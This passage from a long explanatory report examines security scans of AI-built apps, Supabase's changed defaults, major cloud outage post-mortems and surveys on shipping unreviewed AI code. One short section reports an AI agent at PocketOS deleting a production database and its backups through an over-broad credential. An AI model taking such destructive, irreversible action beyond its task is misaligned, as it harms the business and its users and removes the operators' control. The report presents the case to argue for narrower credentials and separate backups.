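Later scans report very different rates, which depend heavily on what each scan counted. In *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), the security company Symbiotic Security examined live sites that use Supabase and were built with Lovable and similar tools. ("Vibe coding" means describing an app to an AI tool and accepting what it builds.) Andrei's *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities* examined source code in public repositories instead. Hyrax (2026) reports the results of another scan, by Launch Ready Code.

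| Scan | What it counted | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic Security | A table that anyone could read with the public key | 3.6% of 1,072 |
| Palmer | Inadequate row-level security on data the homepage used | 10.3% of 1,645 |
| Symbiotic Security | At least one flaw it rated critical | 16% of 1,072 |
| Andrei | At least one flaw he rated critical | 58% of 100 |
| Launch Ready Code | A flaw that could cause a full data breach, account takeover or regulatory incident | 71% of 127 |
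| Symbiotic Security | Any flaw at all | 98% of 1,072 |

The 98% figure is nearly meaningless as a measure of danger. Symbiotic Security found at least one flaw on 1,046 sites, and the same number lacked a browser setting whose absence the company rates as low risk. Andrei's figures are inconsistent, because he reports that 58% of apps have a critical flaw but also that 70% have one specific flaw he rates as critical.

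Symbiotic Security's 3.6% may be too low. The company found the public key on only 308 of the sites, and if it could test databases only on those, the 39 readable ones make up 12.7%, close to Palmer's rate. Its count of 172 sites where anyone could delete records may be too high. It would be odd for far more sites to allow deletion than reading, and the company says it modified no data. If its scanner sent harmless deletion requests and counted every reply without an error, the count would include protected tables, because a blocked deletion can still return success with no rows affected.

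*The guide to guardrails for agentic coding workflows* (Gubitosa, 2026), written for a company that sells code review, mentions a scan of more than 1,400 AI-coded applications that found critical flaws and exposed secrets. The guide doesn't say who ran the scan or how they chose the apps, so the figure is weak evidence. Escape's *Methodology* describes a better-documented scan of 5,600 apps, with similar findings. Escape, another security company, took most of its sample from Lovable's showcase and added apps from search tools and Reddit. It reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. These are counts of findings, and one app can have many, so they don't show what share of apps is at risk.

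Some of the secrets Escape found were Supabase service keys, left in code that every visitor downloads. A service key bypasses row-level security, so an app can have a correct policy on every table and still expose all its data to a stranger.

Scans have also found apps that show private data without requiring a login. In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that the security company Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe-coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data to the open web*, citing WIRED, describes the same research differently. It says the 5,000 were apps with essentially no access controls, and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. The exposed share of the 380,000 is small in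 both accounts, about 1.3% in Axios' and 0.5% in PPC Land's. Axios verified several cases, including one that exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. According to the researchers, some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. A row-level policy offers little protection if the app fetches data with its own privileged key and shows it to everyone.

### Changes to the defaults

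Until 2026, a new table in an ordinary Supabase project was open to the project's web interface as soon as it was created. Anonymous visitors had permission to read, add, change and delete rows, and only row-level security could stop them. If the app's maker forgot to set that up, the data was exposed, but the app still worked normally, so nothing prompted the maker to check.

Supabase first made that step harder to forget. According to its review of its 2025 security work (Supabase, 2026), tables made in its dashboard now have row-level security switched on. Because a script or an agent may create tables outside the dashboard, the company also offers a database trigger that enables row-level security on every new table. It also emails owners about unprotected tables. A table with row-level security but no policy returns nothing, so an app visibly breaks if its maker forgets the policy.

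Supabase then stopped granting these permissions automatically. Its *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that the old default dated from a time when a person reviewed each change to the database, whereas agents now create many tables that nobody reviews. On 30 May 2026, Supabase began making new tables in new projects unreachable through the web interface until somebody grants access. A build record on Coveralls (2026) shows the same change reaching Supabase's command-line tool in June. The company plans to extend the rule to existing projects on 30 October 2026, but existing tables will keep their old permissions, so an app that was open in 2025 will stay open unless its owner restricts access.

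When a request fails for lack of a grant, Supabase's error message includes the exact command that would fix it, so that agents can correct themselves. But if an agent runs that command on a table without row-level security, it exposes every row again, this time through an explicit grant that nobody read. Supabase advises treating the grant, row-level security and the policies as one unit. A merge gate can enforce this by rejecting any migration that grants access to a table without the other two.

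### What a scan from outside can't see

A scan of this kind would reveal almost nothing about the shop, because the shop's database accepts connections only from its own servers. It couldn't show whether the discounts module can write to the orders table, whether anything caps the module's discounts, or whether the live program's password also opens the backups. The published rates describe apps that let browsers call the database directly, so they can't be generalised to all backends.

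Even in those apps, the scans mostly tested what a stranger could do. A scanner needs two accounts to test whether one customer can read another's orders, and Palmer's script never logged in or looked beyond homepages. Escape tried to register accounts automatically, but it describes its results as a lower bound because it avoided aggressive tests. It also left out sites it could identify as educational or medical, where a leak might matter most.

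Other errors inflate the counts. A table of votes or opening hours may be public on purpose. Base44 told Axios that the owners of two apps on Red Access's list had deliberately made them public. Several platforms also complained that Red Access hadn't supplied the addresses they needed to check its claims. Automatic tools raise false alarms even when they can read the code. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web apps analyzed* ran several of them on a large set of apps generated by language models for the study, and found that most of the reported flaws weren't real.

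None of these scans compared the apps with similar ones written by people, so they can't show that AI tools make missing policies more common. They also can't show whether anyone had read the code before release, because an open table looks the same from outside whether its maker never checked the policies or checked them and misunderstood what they allowed.

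## Outage and breach reports: where boundaries held and where they failed

A scan can find a missing boundary, but it can't show what a boundary does when a real fault reaches it. The best public evidence of that is the reports some operators publish after large outages, which trace the fault through the operator's systems. The most detailed cover Google Cloud in June 2025, AWS in October 2025, Cloudflare in November 2025 and Microsoft 365 in November 2026.

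None of the four companies blamed AI-written code. Microsoft called its outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a public statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Declares Code Red After Nearly 24-Hour Outage Hit Users Worldwide* (2026). The cases are still relevant to unread changes because each fault got past its company's usual checks, and some faults in unread changes will too.

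### Settings and data that skipped the stages

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. Its Service Control system checks requests from their programs against quotas, which limit how much of a service each customer may use. On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing an extra quota check, one region at a time. According to BTW Media, the release went smoothly because the faulty part of the new code would run only after a later change to the quota policies.

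That change came on 12 June, when an automated update wrote a policy with blank fields to the database. According to Google's report, as quoted in Willison (2025), the database copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region at once.

Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers received a surge of "service unavailable" errors, according to a copy of the report that Ventrata, a customer, posted for its users. According to Google's first statement, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers bypassed the quota check and restored most regions within two hours. Recovery took much longer in us-central1, where the policy database became overloaded.

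Google had released the code in stages, but none of the stages ran the faulty part. The new check also had no feature flag. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's view that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before customers were affected. This is plausible only if the flag had still been off for most regions when the blank policy arrived on 12 June, two weeks after the release began. If the flag had been on everywhere by then, the policy would still have crashed Service Control in every region. Copying the policy to one region first would have contained the fault in either case.

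Google promised to address both gaps by putting changes to critical programs behind flags that start switched off, and by spreading globally copied data in steps. It would also redesign Service Control to let requests through when a check fails. That is sensible for a quota, because at worst some customers use more than their share for a while. The shop should do the opposite with its 20% cap on discounts. If the checkout can't read the cap, it should charge full price, because letting every discount through would remove the limit just when something has gone wrong.

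Cloudflare's outage five months later followed a similar path. Cloudflare passes web traffic to its customers' sites through a program called a proxy. One module of the proxy scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a "feature file" that lists the traits to consider. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed some permissions in that database. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change was part of an effort to improve containment by applying limits to each user's queries, so that one bad query couldn't affect other users. After the change, the database also listed the columns of some underlying tables that it had previously left out. The query that built the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying the database, so it now returned many of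 them twice.

The proxy normally used about 60 features and allowed at most 200, to stop the module from taking unlimited memory. When the new file exceeded that limit, the code that checked it correctly reported an error, but the calling code didn't handle the error and the proxy crashed. In the shop, this would be like the payments module rejecting a 30% discount and then shutting down the checkout instead of charging full price.

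Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time. The query ran every five minutes and produced a good file if it ran on a part with the old permissions, or a bad file if it ran on a part with the new ones. Each file went to the whole network, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack because of this pattern and because Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, had coincidentally gone down too. The gradual rollout delayed the diagnosis, and it didn't reduce the number of people exposed because it divided the database's machines rather than Cloudflare's customers.

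Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped flowing during the outage, its worst since 2019. Errors began at 11:28, traffic had mostly returned by 14:30 after engineers installed an older file, and all systems worked normally by 17:06.

Customers on an older version of the proxy had no crashes, but their bot module gave every request a score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Sites on that version that didn't use the scores were unaffected. A module that keeps running after a bad input therefore needs a safe value to return, and which value is safe depends on how others use it.

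Cloudflare's first remedies, listed on the day of the outage, were to check its own generated files as strictly as customers' input, add more switches for turning features off across the network, stop error reports from using up its machines' resources, and review how every module in the proxy fails. None of these involved releasing the file in stages. In December, after a second outage in which another setting had gone to the whole network at once, Cloudflare's "Code Orange: Fail Small" programme committed it to releasing configuration in monitored stages, as it already did with new programs.

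Cloudflare has good reason to send the bot file quickly, because bots change tactics quickly. But a file that crashes the proxy does so almost as soon as it arrives, so testing each file on a small group of machines for one minute would have revealed the problem and still left four minutes before the next file.

An agent could easily make a change like Cloudflare's. It might give the shop's reporting tool access to a second copy of the price list, and a query written years earlier would then return every lamp twice. An import rule would not catch this, because neither piece of code refers to the other. The module that reads the list has to check each new list and keep using the previous one if the check fails.

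### Checks that let a bad change through

AWS divides its services into Regions, each with several separate groups of data centres called Availability Zones. Its outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia Region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that keeps DynamoDB's entry up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a different Availability Zone, apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one fails.

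The fault needed an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor put the newest into effect.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's entry and overwrote the newest plan with its old one. It had already made its check and didn't repeat it.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the old plan that was now in force.

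DynamoDB's entry then contained no addresses, and the deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. The check in the first step was correct when the Enactor made it but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. Lefeuvre and colleagues warn of the same danger with values in shared memory.

The three Enactors ran on separate machines but shared the DNS entry and the set of plans. This separation protects against a broken machine, but not against a fault in how the Enactors interact. With only one Enactor, this sequence couldn't have happened.

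The faults that followed lasted much longer than the first one:

| Service in Northern Virginia | Trouble (Pacific time) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Its DNS entry was empty |
| New virtual servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | The system that manages physical servers needed DynamoDB, then had a huge backlog |
| Network load balancers, which spread traffic over servers | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | New servers failed health checks because their network settings arrived late |

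The managing system holds a short lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. The leases ran out while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. This took so long that renewals expired before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

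The load balancers' safety mechanism also made the outage worse. It moves traffic out of an Availability Zone when health checks fail there, but many of the servers that failed the checks were working, so it removed capacity that customers needed until engineers switched it off at 9:36 am. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and the DynamoDB fault accounted for less than three of them.

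AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, adding tests of the recovery process, and slowing incoming work when queues grow. The load balancer limit is a boundary around a safety mechanism, and the shop may need one for its automatic switch-off, because a faulty health check could otherwise disable all five modules.

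Other checks have failed because changes bypassed them. In October 2025 a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs traffic to many websites. Microsoft's automatic checks should have blocked it, but a software defect let deployments bypass them, according to the company's account in InfoQ (2025). According to a forum post cited by InfoQ, the damage spread to email and games because Microsoft's sign-in service sat behind the same network, so people couldn't log in to products that were otherwise working.

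A third kind of failure occurred in an Azure outage on 23 July 2026, which began when Microsoft started repairing an optical network device in its West US region. Messageware, an email-security company, writes that a well-designed safety check failed because a bug elsewhere in the automation had corrupted the information it received. The company counts two similar cases in 2026, at Cloudflare in February and at Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in May. It argues that a check should compare a planned action with what a person originally asked for, because comparing it with another program's output repeats that program's mistakes. This is a vendor's reading of a few incidents, but the advice suits merge gates. If the shop's gate relies on the agent's summary of which files have changed, and the summary omits the file with the 20% cap, the gate won't require the owner's approval, so it should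 get the list from the codebase.

### Microsoft's dormant fault

Connections to Microsoft 365 pass through gateway servers, and in July 2026 Microsoft changed the Windows software on them. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports an account from Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Copilot and related products. He said the change went through Microsoft's staged release over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

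It contained a locking fault. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks could be waiting that a server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and can run more tasks at once, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. A longer canary at ordinary load would probably have missed the fault too. A test on the newest machines with more traffic than usual would have had a better chance of catching it.

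Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the fault on 12 November, and considers the combination normal for a service without the defect. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of use, Teams traffic had moved to the gateway that Exchange Online (Microsoft's email service) uses, and North American traffic was at its peak. Lamanna first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, while the final report, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, attributes it to routine work to install a new version.

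When servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to those that still worked. If total traffic stays the same, the load on each remaining server rises as follows:

| Servers out of use | Load on each remaining server |
|---|---|
| None | Normal |
| 14% | 1.16 times normal |
| 50% | Twice normal |
| 80% | Five times normal |

Moving traffic off a failed server helps when the fault is confined to that server, but when heavy load caused the failure, it shifts that load onto other servers and can make them fail too. According to Lamanna, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies the 80% figure to North America alone.

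The gateway consists of thousands of "capacity units", which Microsoft groups by region and separates with bulkheads to contain failures, according to Head Topics' *Microsoft365大規模障害の原因は設計上の欠陥と負荷集中による連鎖停止* (2026). Another problem stopped the bulkheads from working, and the failure spread worldwide. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) notes that Microsoft's preliminary report didn't identify that problem.

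The change was also hard to undo because Microsoft's usual rollback tools were no use against a change that was months old. Each server needed two restarts, one to free it and one to activate the repair, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. Engineers had to remove them in batches, repair them and return them gradually. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the start of the outage at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and the end of its impact at 16:10 UTC the next day, 23 hours and 50 minutes later.

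The outage caused damage in more than 70 countries. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled operations and that urgent referrals were disrupted, including some for cancer. It also cites a research firm's estimate of about $7 billion in losses, without explaining the method. Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (2026) gives a firmer number. People submitted more than 7.7 million reports within 60 hours to Downdetector, an outage tracker owned by Kehoe's employer, though some may have submitted several and most of those affected probably submitted none.

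Microsoft found no permanently lost business email. Messages waited in queues, and the company extended the time the service would keep trying to deliver them from 24 hours to 48. The queues preserved messages that might otherwise have been lost, but the delay still hurt people who needed a message that day.

Microsoft plans to shrink its failure zones, split the gateway's capacity into separate parts and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). It is also working on load shedding, in which an overloaded server rejects some requests so that it can keep answering the rest. This addresses the chain reaction directly, because a server that sheds load doesn't fail and send all its traffic to the next one.

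Microsoft also wants to resolve any future worldwide incident within an hour, and to get urgent security fixes safely onto every server within an hour of detecting a problem. One recent security fix took five to six days. The one-hour target for fixes conflicts with staged release, because it leaves time for perhaps five stages of twelve minutes each. That would catch a change that crashes servers immediately, but not one that fails only at peak load. Microsoft may reasonably accept that risk when attackers are already using a security hole, but it also needs a rule that keeps ordinary changes off the emergency route.

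### What kept working

Most of these reports also describe a system that escaped damage. These systems are useful evidence because other parts of the same service were exposed to the same fault without the same protection.

Virtual servers already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy throughout AWS's outage, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones. The control plane, which creates and changes servers, needed DynamoDB, but the part that runs them didn't. BTW Media finds a similar pattern at Google, where services that customers had already set up were disrupted less than requests for anything new. If the shop's discounts module keeps a copy of the coupon list in memory, it can keep working when the system that edits coupons fails.

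The divide is less clear in a later Azure incident. On 30 September 2026, customers of several Azure networking services had intermittent trouble managing them for almost six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Some recently upgraded gateways also couldn't get the settings they needed from the control plane. This separation doesn't help a part that has to fetch its settings before it can work.

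AWS's Regions, which are designed to fail separately, mostly held as well. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other Regions could use them throughout, although changes passing between those copies and Northern Virginia were delayed. The copies had caught up by 2:32 am. But a defect in the data-analysis service Redshift made it contact Northern Virginia to look up certain users, wherever the customer was. For about an hour and a half, customers in every Region whose logins depended on that lookup couldn't run queries. Those whose user accounts were stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

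During the outage, AWS's support site moved to another Region as intended but still locked out legitimate customers. The site was designed to bypass the system that holds account details if that system didn't respond, but the system returned wrong responses instead. A rule for missing responses doesn't cover wrong ones, so the shop's checkout needs both its one-second time limit and its check on the size of the discount.

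The clearest comparison comes from Microsoft 365, which runs two gateways of different design so that services can move from one to the other. During an outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved their traffic and recovered earlier, though features that needed Exchange data, such as calendars, still had problems. Exchange Online could not move, "for scale reasons" in Microsoft's words, so most of its users had to wait for repairs to the gateway. The second gateway had also helped cause the outage, because moving Teams traffic between the two had added load where Exchange was already vulnerable. A second gateway protects the services that can switch to it, but each gateway needs enough capacity for all the traffic that might move to it.

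The West US outage of July 2026 is the best example of a fault that stayed in one region. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) puts the duration at about five hours, based on Microsoft's timeline. Like a cell, the region limited the harm to fewer customers, but it did not protect those who had put everything in West US. Messageware cites a monitoring firm that counted at least 19 outside services with trouble, 16 of which still had open incidents after Microsoft declared its own recovery.

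### Changes made with AI tools

Much less has been published about AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon note about "gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon disputed the note, saying that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

The note and the company's reply could both be true. If an engineer follows bad advice from an AI tool and types the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but not AI-written. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the narrower description. Settling where the changes came from wouldn't establish which boundaries they crossed or what would have stopped them.

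A flaw that entered one of the data company Snowflake's repositories in June 2026 has a clearer origin, because the commit named an AI tool as co-author. That proves the tool took part, but not that it wrote the faulty lines or that nobody read them before the merge, so the flaw isn't a confirmed case of an unread change going wrong.

At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database and its backups, using a credential that allowed far more than its task required. Because the agent did the damage while it was working, this was mainly a failure to confine the agent rather than a fault in released code. But any program with the same credential could have done the same. A credential limited to the task would have protected the database, and backups in a separate account would have survived its deletion.

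These three cases are too few to show whether AI-assisted changes cause more harm than other changes. They also became public for different reasons, and none has a published account as detailed as those from AWS or Cloudflare. The PocketOS case shows that an agent can turn an over-broad permission into a total loss, but a careless person or a script with the same credential could have done so too.

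### Why contained faults rarely appear in public

Operators mostly publish reports about their worst incidents. AWS's list of post-event summaries has seven entries from August 2019 to October 2025, about one a year. Google Cloud has reserved its incident reports for events with "very wide and serious impact". Faults that a boundary keeps small fall below that threshold.

The record is distorted when companies publish reports only about faults that escape a boundary. Suppose two companies each have 100 faults. The first company's boundaries contain 99 of them and the second's contain 90, so the first publishes one report and the second publishes ten. Every report describes a boundary that failed. Readers could compare the companies only if they knew how many faults each company had, and companies rarely publish that number.

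Accounts of release tools have the opposite bias. CloudKitchens published how many releases its canaries had blocked, but companies with disappointing tools have little reason to publish their results. Combining the two kinds of report doesn't give a success rate either, because they cover different companies and their figures are counts of different things.

Operators also investigate their own incidents and choose what to include in the reports. Microsoft's explanation of its missing capacity changed within days, and its first report left out why the bulkheads had failed. Outsiders usually can't check such details. The reports are most reliable on the route a fault took, since engineers need to get that right to prevent a repeat, and on how systems such as Teams and Exchange differed within one outage. Readers can't tell from them how often a type of boundary works.

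Contained faults can be misleading inside a company too. According to an internal Microsoft memo quoted by IBTimes UK, Lamanna said the gateway had gone through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. When the barriers keep each failure small, a team may conclude that the design is sound, although some of those failures might have been early signs of a larger problem. A team that merges unread changes should therefore record the faults its boundaries stop as well as those that escape. For the shop, that means logging each discount the cap rejects and each release the canary blocks, with a note of what would have happened otherwise.

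The table leaves out Amazon's shop and the Snowflake flaw, because too little is known about the boundaries involved.

| Incident | Boundary missing | Boundary bypassed or failed | Boundary that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Flag on the new code; staged copying of policies | Release by region, which never ran the faulty code | Separation of running services from the control plane, in part |
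| AWS, October 2025 | Limit on how much capacity failed health checks could remove | Check for old plans; independence of the three Enactors | Separation of running servers from the control plane; Regions, with exceptions such as Redshift |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Separate route for sign-in, according to a forum post | Automatic checks on new configurations | None described |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Staged release of the feature file; safe response to a bad file | Limit of 200 features, which crashed the proxy when it was exceeded | None for most traffic |
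| Azure West US, July 2026 | None described | Safety check that received corrupted information | Separation between regions |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Second route for Exchange; load shedding | Staged release; bulkheads between regions; rollback tools | Second gateway for Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive; email queues |
| PocketOS | Credential limited to the task; backups beyond its reach | None described | None described |

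## How widely these patterns are used

The outage reports come from some of the world's largest operators, which had bulkheads, regions and staged releases. It is much harder to find out how many other companies have them. Survey organisers seldom ask about them by name, so most published figures measure something related.

The largest relevant survey is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, questioned nearly 5,000 technology professionals worldwide in June and July 2025, with funding from outside sponsors. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, published the results of its annual survey (CNCF, 2026) and *State of Cloud Native Development* (2025), which covers the technologies developers use. Qodo, which sells code review, commissioned a survey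 of 500 people in the US about how their organisations check AI-written code.

| Boundary | Closest figure | Sample and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced module rules | No figure found | | |
| Merge gates | 21% of organisations have no automated gates | 500 people in the US | Qodo |
| Required human review | About 14% of merged pull requests by people had no human review | Public GitHub projects, to early 2026 | Agarwal and colleagues, university researchers |
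| Code owners | No figure found | | |
| Service isolation | 82% of container users run Kubernetes in live systems | Annual survey, published January 2026 | CNCF |
| Service isolation | 56% of backend developers count as "cloud native" | Developers, third quarter of 2025 | CNCF |
| Canary releases | No figure found | | |
| Feature flags | No figure found | | |
| Automatic rollback | No figure found, but 21.3% generally restore service within an hour | Nearly 5,000 professionals, mid-2025 | DORA |
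| Cells | No figure found | | |
| Row-level security | No figure found for backends in general | | |

### Containers, gates and recovery times

The 82% figure leaves out everyone who doesn't use containers, and it doesn't show how teams divide their programs. If the shop put all five modules in one container and ran it on Kubernetes, it would count towards the 82%, but the discounts code could still read every customer's address. Even if each module has its own container, Kubernetes lets all the containers contact each other over the network unless the team adds rules against it.

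The 56% figure is an even less direct measure of boundaries. CNCF classes backend developers as cloud native if they use at least three technologies from a list that includes containers, messaging services, event-driven architecture, and observability tools, which record what a running program does. A developer could qualify with the last three and still run the whole shop as a single process.

If 21% of organisations have no automated gates, about four in five have at least one. That gate could be a rule that keeps discounts out of the database, or only a check that the code is neatly formatted. Such checks reject a lot of code. An O'Reilly article cites data from CircleCI, which runs builds and tests for thousands of teams. The build success rate across 28 million automated workflows was 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Unreliable tests cause some of the failures, so not every failed build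 had a fault in its code.

DORA asked how long it generally takes to restore service after a change damages it. Of the respondents, 21.3% said less than an hour, 35.3% said between an hour and a day, and about 43% said a day or more. A team whose automatic rollback worked for most bad releases would be in the fastest group, so probably no more than about a fifth of respondents have such a system. The share may be much lower, because engineers can also restore an old version by hand within an hour.

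About 55% of DORA's respondents release less than once a week. Their releases probably combine many changes, which makes each release harder to undo cleanly. About 38% of all respondents said that more than 16% of their changes damage service and need repair.

DORA's figures may already be out of date for teams that use agents. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never used AI in "agent mode", in which it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. Most respondents were therefore describing how they release code that people wrote or closely supervised.

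A survey about release risk is more relevant to canaries and feature flags. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *Managing Risk in Modern Software Delivery* is based on this survey and was sponsored by LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags. LaunchDarkly's own page about the survey, also titled *Managing Risk in Modern Software Delivery*, reports that 56% of respondents' organisations have release errors at least monthly. It also reports that "high-maturity" teams are moving from all-at-once releases to phased ones and flags, but this doesn't show how many teams have made the change.

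According to a summary on Plushcap, only 6% of organisations in that survey can detect release problems in real time, and many still roll back by hand. A canary release protects users from a fault only if the team notices it before the full release.

### Surveys that link AI code to failures

For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 US managers and executives at organisations that use AI to write software. Of these, 62% said their teams often or always trust AI-written code enough to ship it without checking it line by line. Only 5% restrict vibe coding to work outside live services, and none ban it.

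Almost all the managers (94%) rated this code above code written by people. Yet 78% reported that production incidents had increased over the past year, and 82% had experienced at least one production failure from AI-generated code in the past six months. At least three-quarters also had more microservices than a year earlier. More services don't necessarily mean better containment, and about three in ten respondents reported integration failures, in which parts of a system don't work together.

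*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site LeadDev, describes a similar survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026, and 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. They also reported that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (Digital IT News) also gives a figure of 81%, for production failures tied to AI-generated code, from a survey of more than 200 technology leaders.

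Three surveys with nearly the same result look like strong evidence that AI code is unreliable, but reliable AI code could produce the same result. Suppose AI writes 60% of a company's code, that code fails exactly as often as code written by people, and the company has two production failures in six months. The chance that at least one of them comes from AI code is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

That is slightly higher than the surveys found. An increase in incidents is also hard to interpret, because New Relic says its respondents release more often than before. A team that releases twice as many changes will have about twice as many incidents, even if each change is no more likely to cause one.

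To show that AI code is worse, researchers would need to compare it with human-written code of similar difficulty. New Relic reports that AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many critical runtime problems, but it links that figure to a paper by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then attributed the figure to the New Relic study, which makes one company's claim look like two separate findings.

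New Relic suggests that unchecked code may be behind the incidents. One could test this by comparing managers whose teams often ship unchecked code with those whose teams don't, but the report's section on trust doesn't include this comparison. So many respondents report unchecked code, and so many report a production failure, that about 51% would report both even if the two were unrelated.

The respondents also decided for themselves whether AI had caused a failure. Nearly half of New Relic's respondents were vice-presidents or more senior, and they probably investigate few faults themselves. In Undo's survey, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem. If wrong diagnoses are that common, some of the outages respondents blame on AI may have had other causes.

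The sponsors also have an interest in the answers, because each chose questions about a problem that its own product addresses. They may still be right about those problems. New Relic, which sells monitoring, reports that 96% of its respondents, all of whom had authority to buy software, consider observability very or extremely important for AI code. Lightrun, which sells debugging tools, reports in *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production. Sonar, which sells code checking, describes a "verification bottleneck" in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026).

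The high rating for AI code is weak evidence too. New Relic explains in its press release that the rating reflects "subjective clarity at the time of code review", not how the code performs in live incidents. Of the same managers, 74% said that at least a quarter of their AI code needs significant rework.

The figures of 62% and 35% are more useful as rough signs that large companies ship code their engineers haven't fully checked or understood. But "without line-by-line checks" covers code that somebody skimmed as well as code that nobody opened. Pull request records are firmer evidence. At the mid-sized firm that He and colleagues studied, 32% of pull requests were getting no human review by the end of the period.

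### What engineers say takes the place of reading

In a July 2026 study, Agarwal and colleagues examined what people write in public about code review. They collected 7,630 web articles and 31,079 Reddit threads, used a language model to remove those that weren't really about code review, and kept only documents from 2025 and 2026. They then drew a random sample of 3,100 from the roughly 9,100 that remained.

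Three AI agents labelled the arguments in each document and attached an exact quotation to every label. One agent worked neutrally, one looked for ways AI might weaken review, and one looked for ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers then used the labels to map causes and effects by hand. The map has 26 factors, such as the number of changes waiting for review and the reviewers' skill, and 67 links between them.

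Engineers in these documents describe several alternatives to reading every line. Some teams let AI reviewers make a first pass or do the whole review. This speeds up review, but the engineers disagree about whether it improves the code. Some report that AI reviewers find real defects that span several files, while others say the AI reviewers notice poor style but miss faults that appear only under load.

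Other engineers now review what a change is meant to do and how it fits the system's design, leaving the details to automatic checks. According to the study's map, they can do this carefully and still lose track of how the code works. Engineers also recommend sorting changes by risk, so that a person approves only the important ones. This shortens the wait for routine changes, which grows when a person must approve everything. Some reviewers skim, especially when the code looks polished.

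All of these methods inspect or sort changes, and none limits what a change can do after release. Engineers may still use such limits. The researchers searched for writing about code review, so their sample would rarely have included an article about database permissions.

The map includes a warning for teams that plan to read only their trusted core. Engineers argue that people learn to review by writing code and reviewing other people's work in depth. A team that stops doing both may gradually lose the skill it needs to check the few files that enforce its boundaries.

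The study can't show how common any of these practices are. Its documents are arguments by people who chose to publish them, including early adopters and companies with something to sell, and language models may have written some of them. The AI agents may have mislabelled passages, and a different team could have developed a different theory. Agarwal and colleagues present theirs for others to test.

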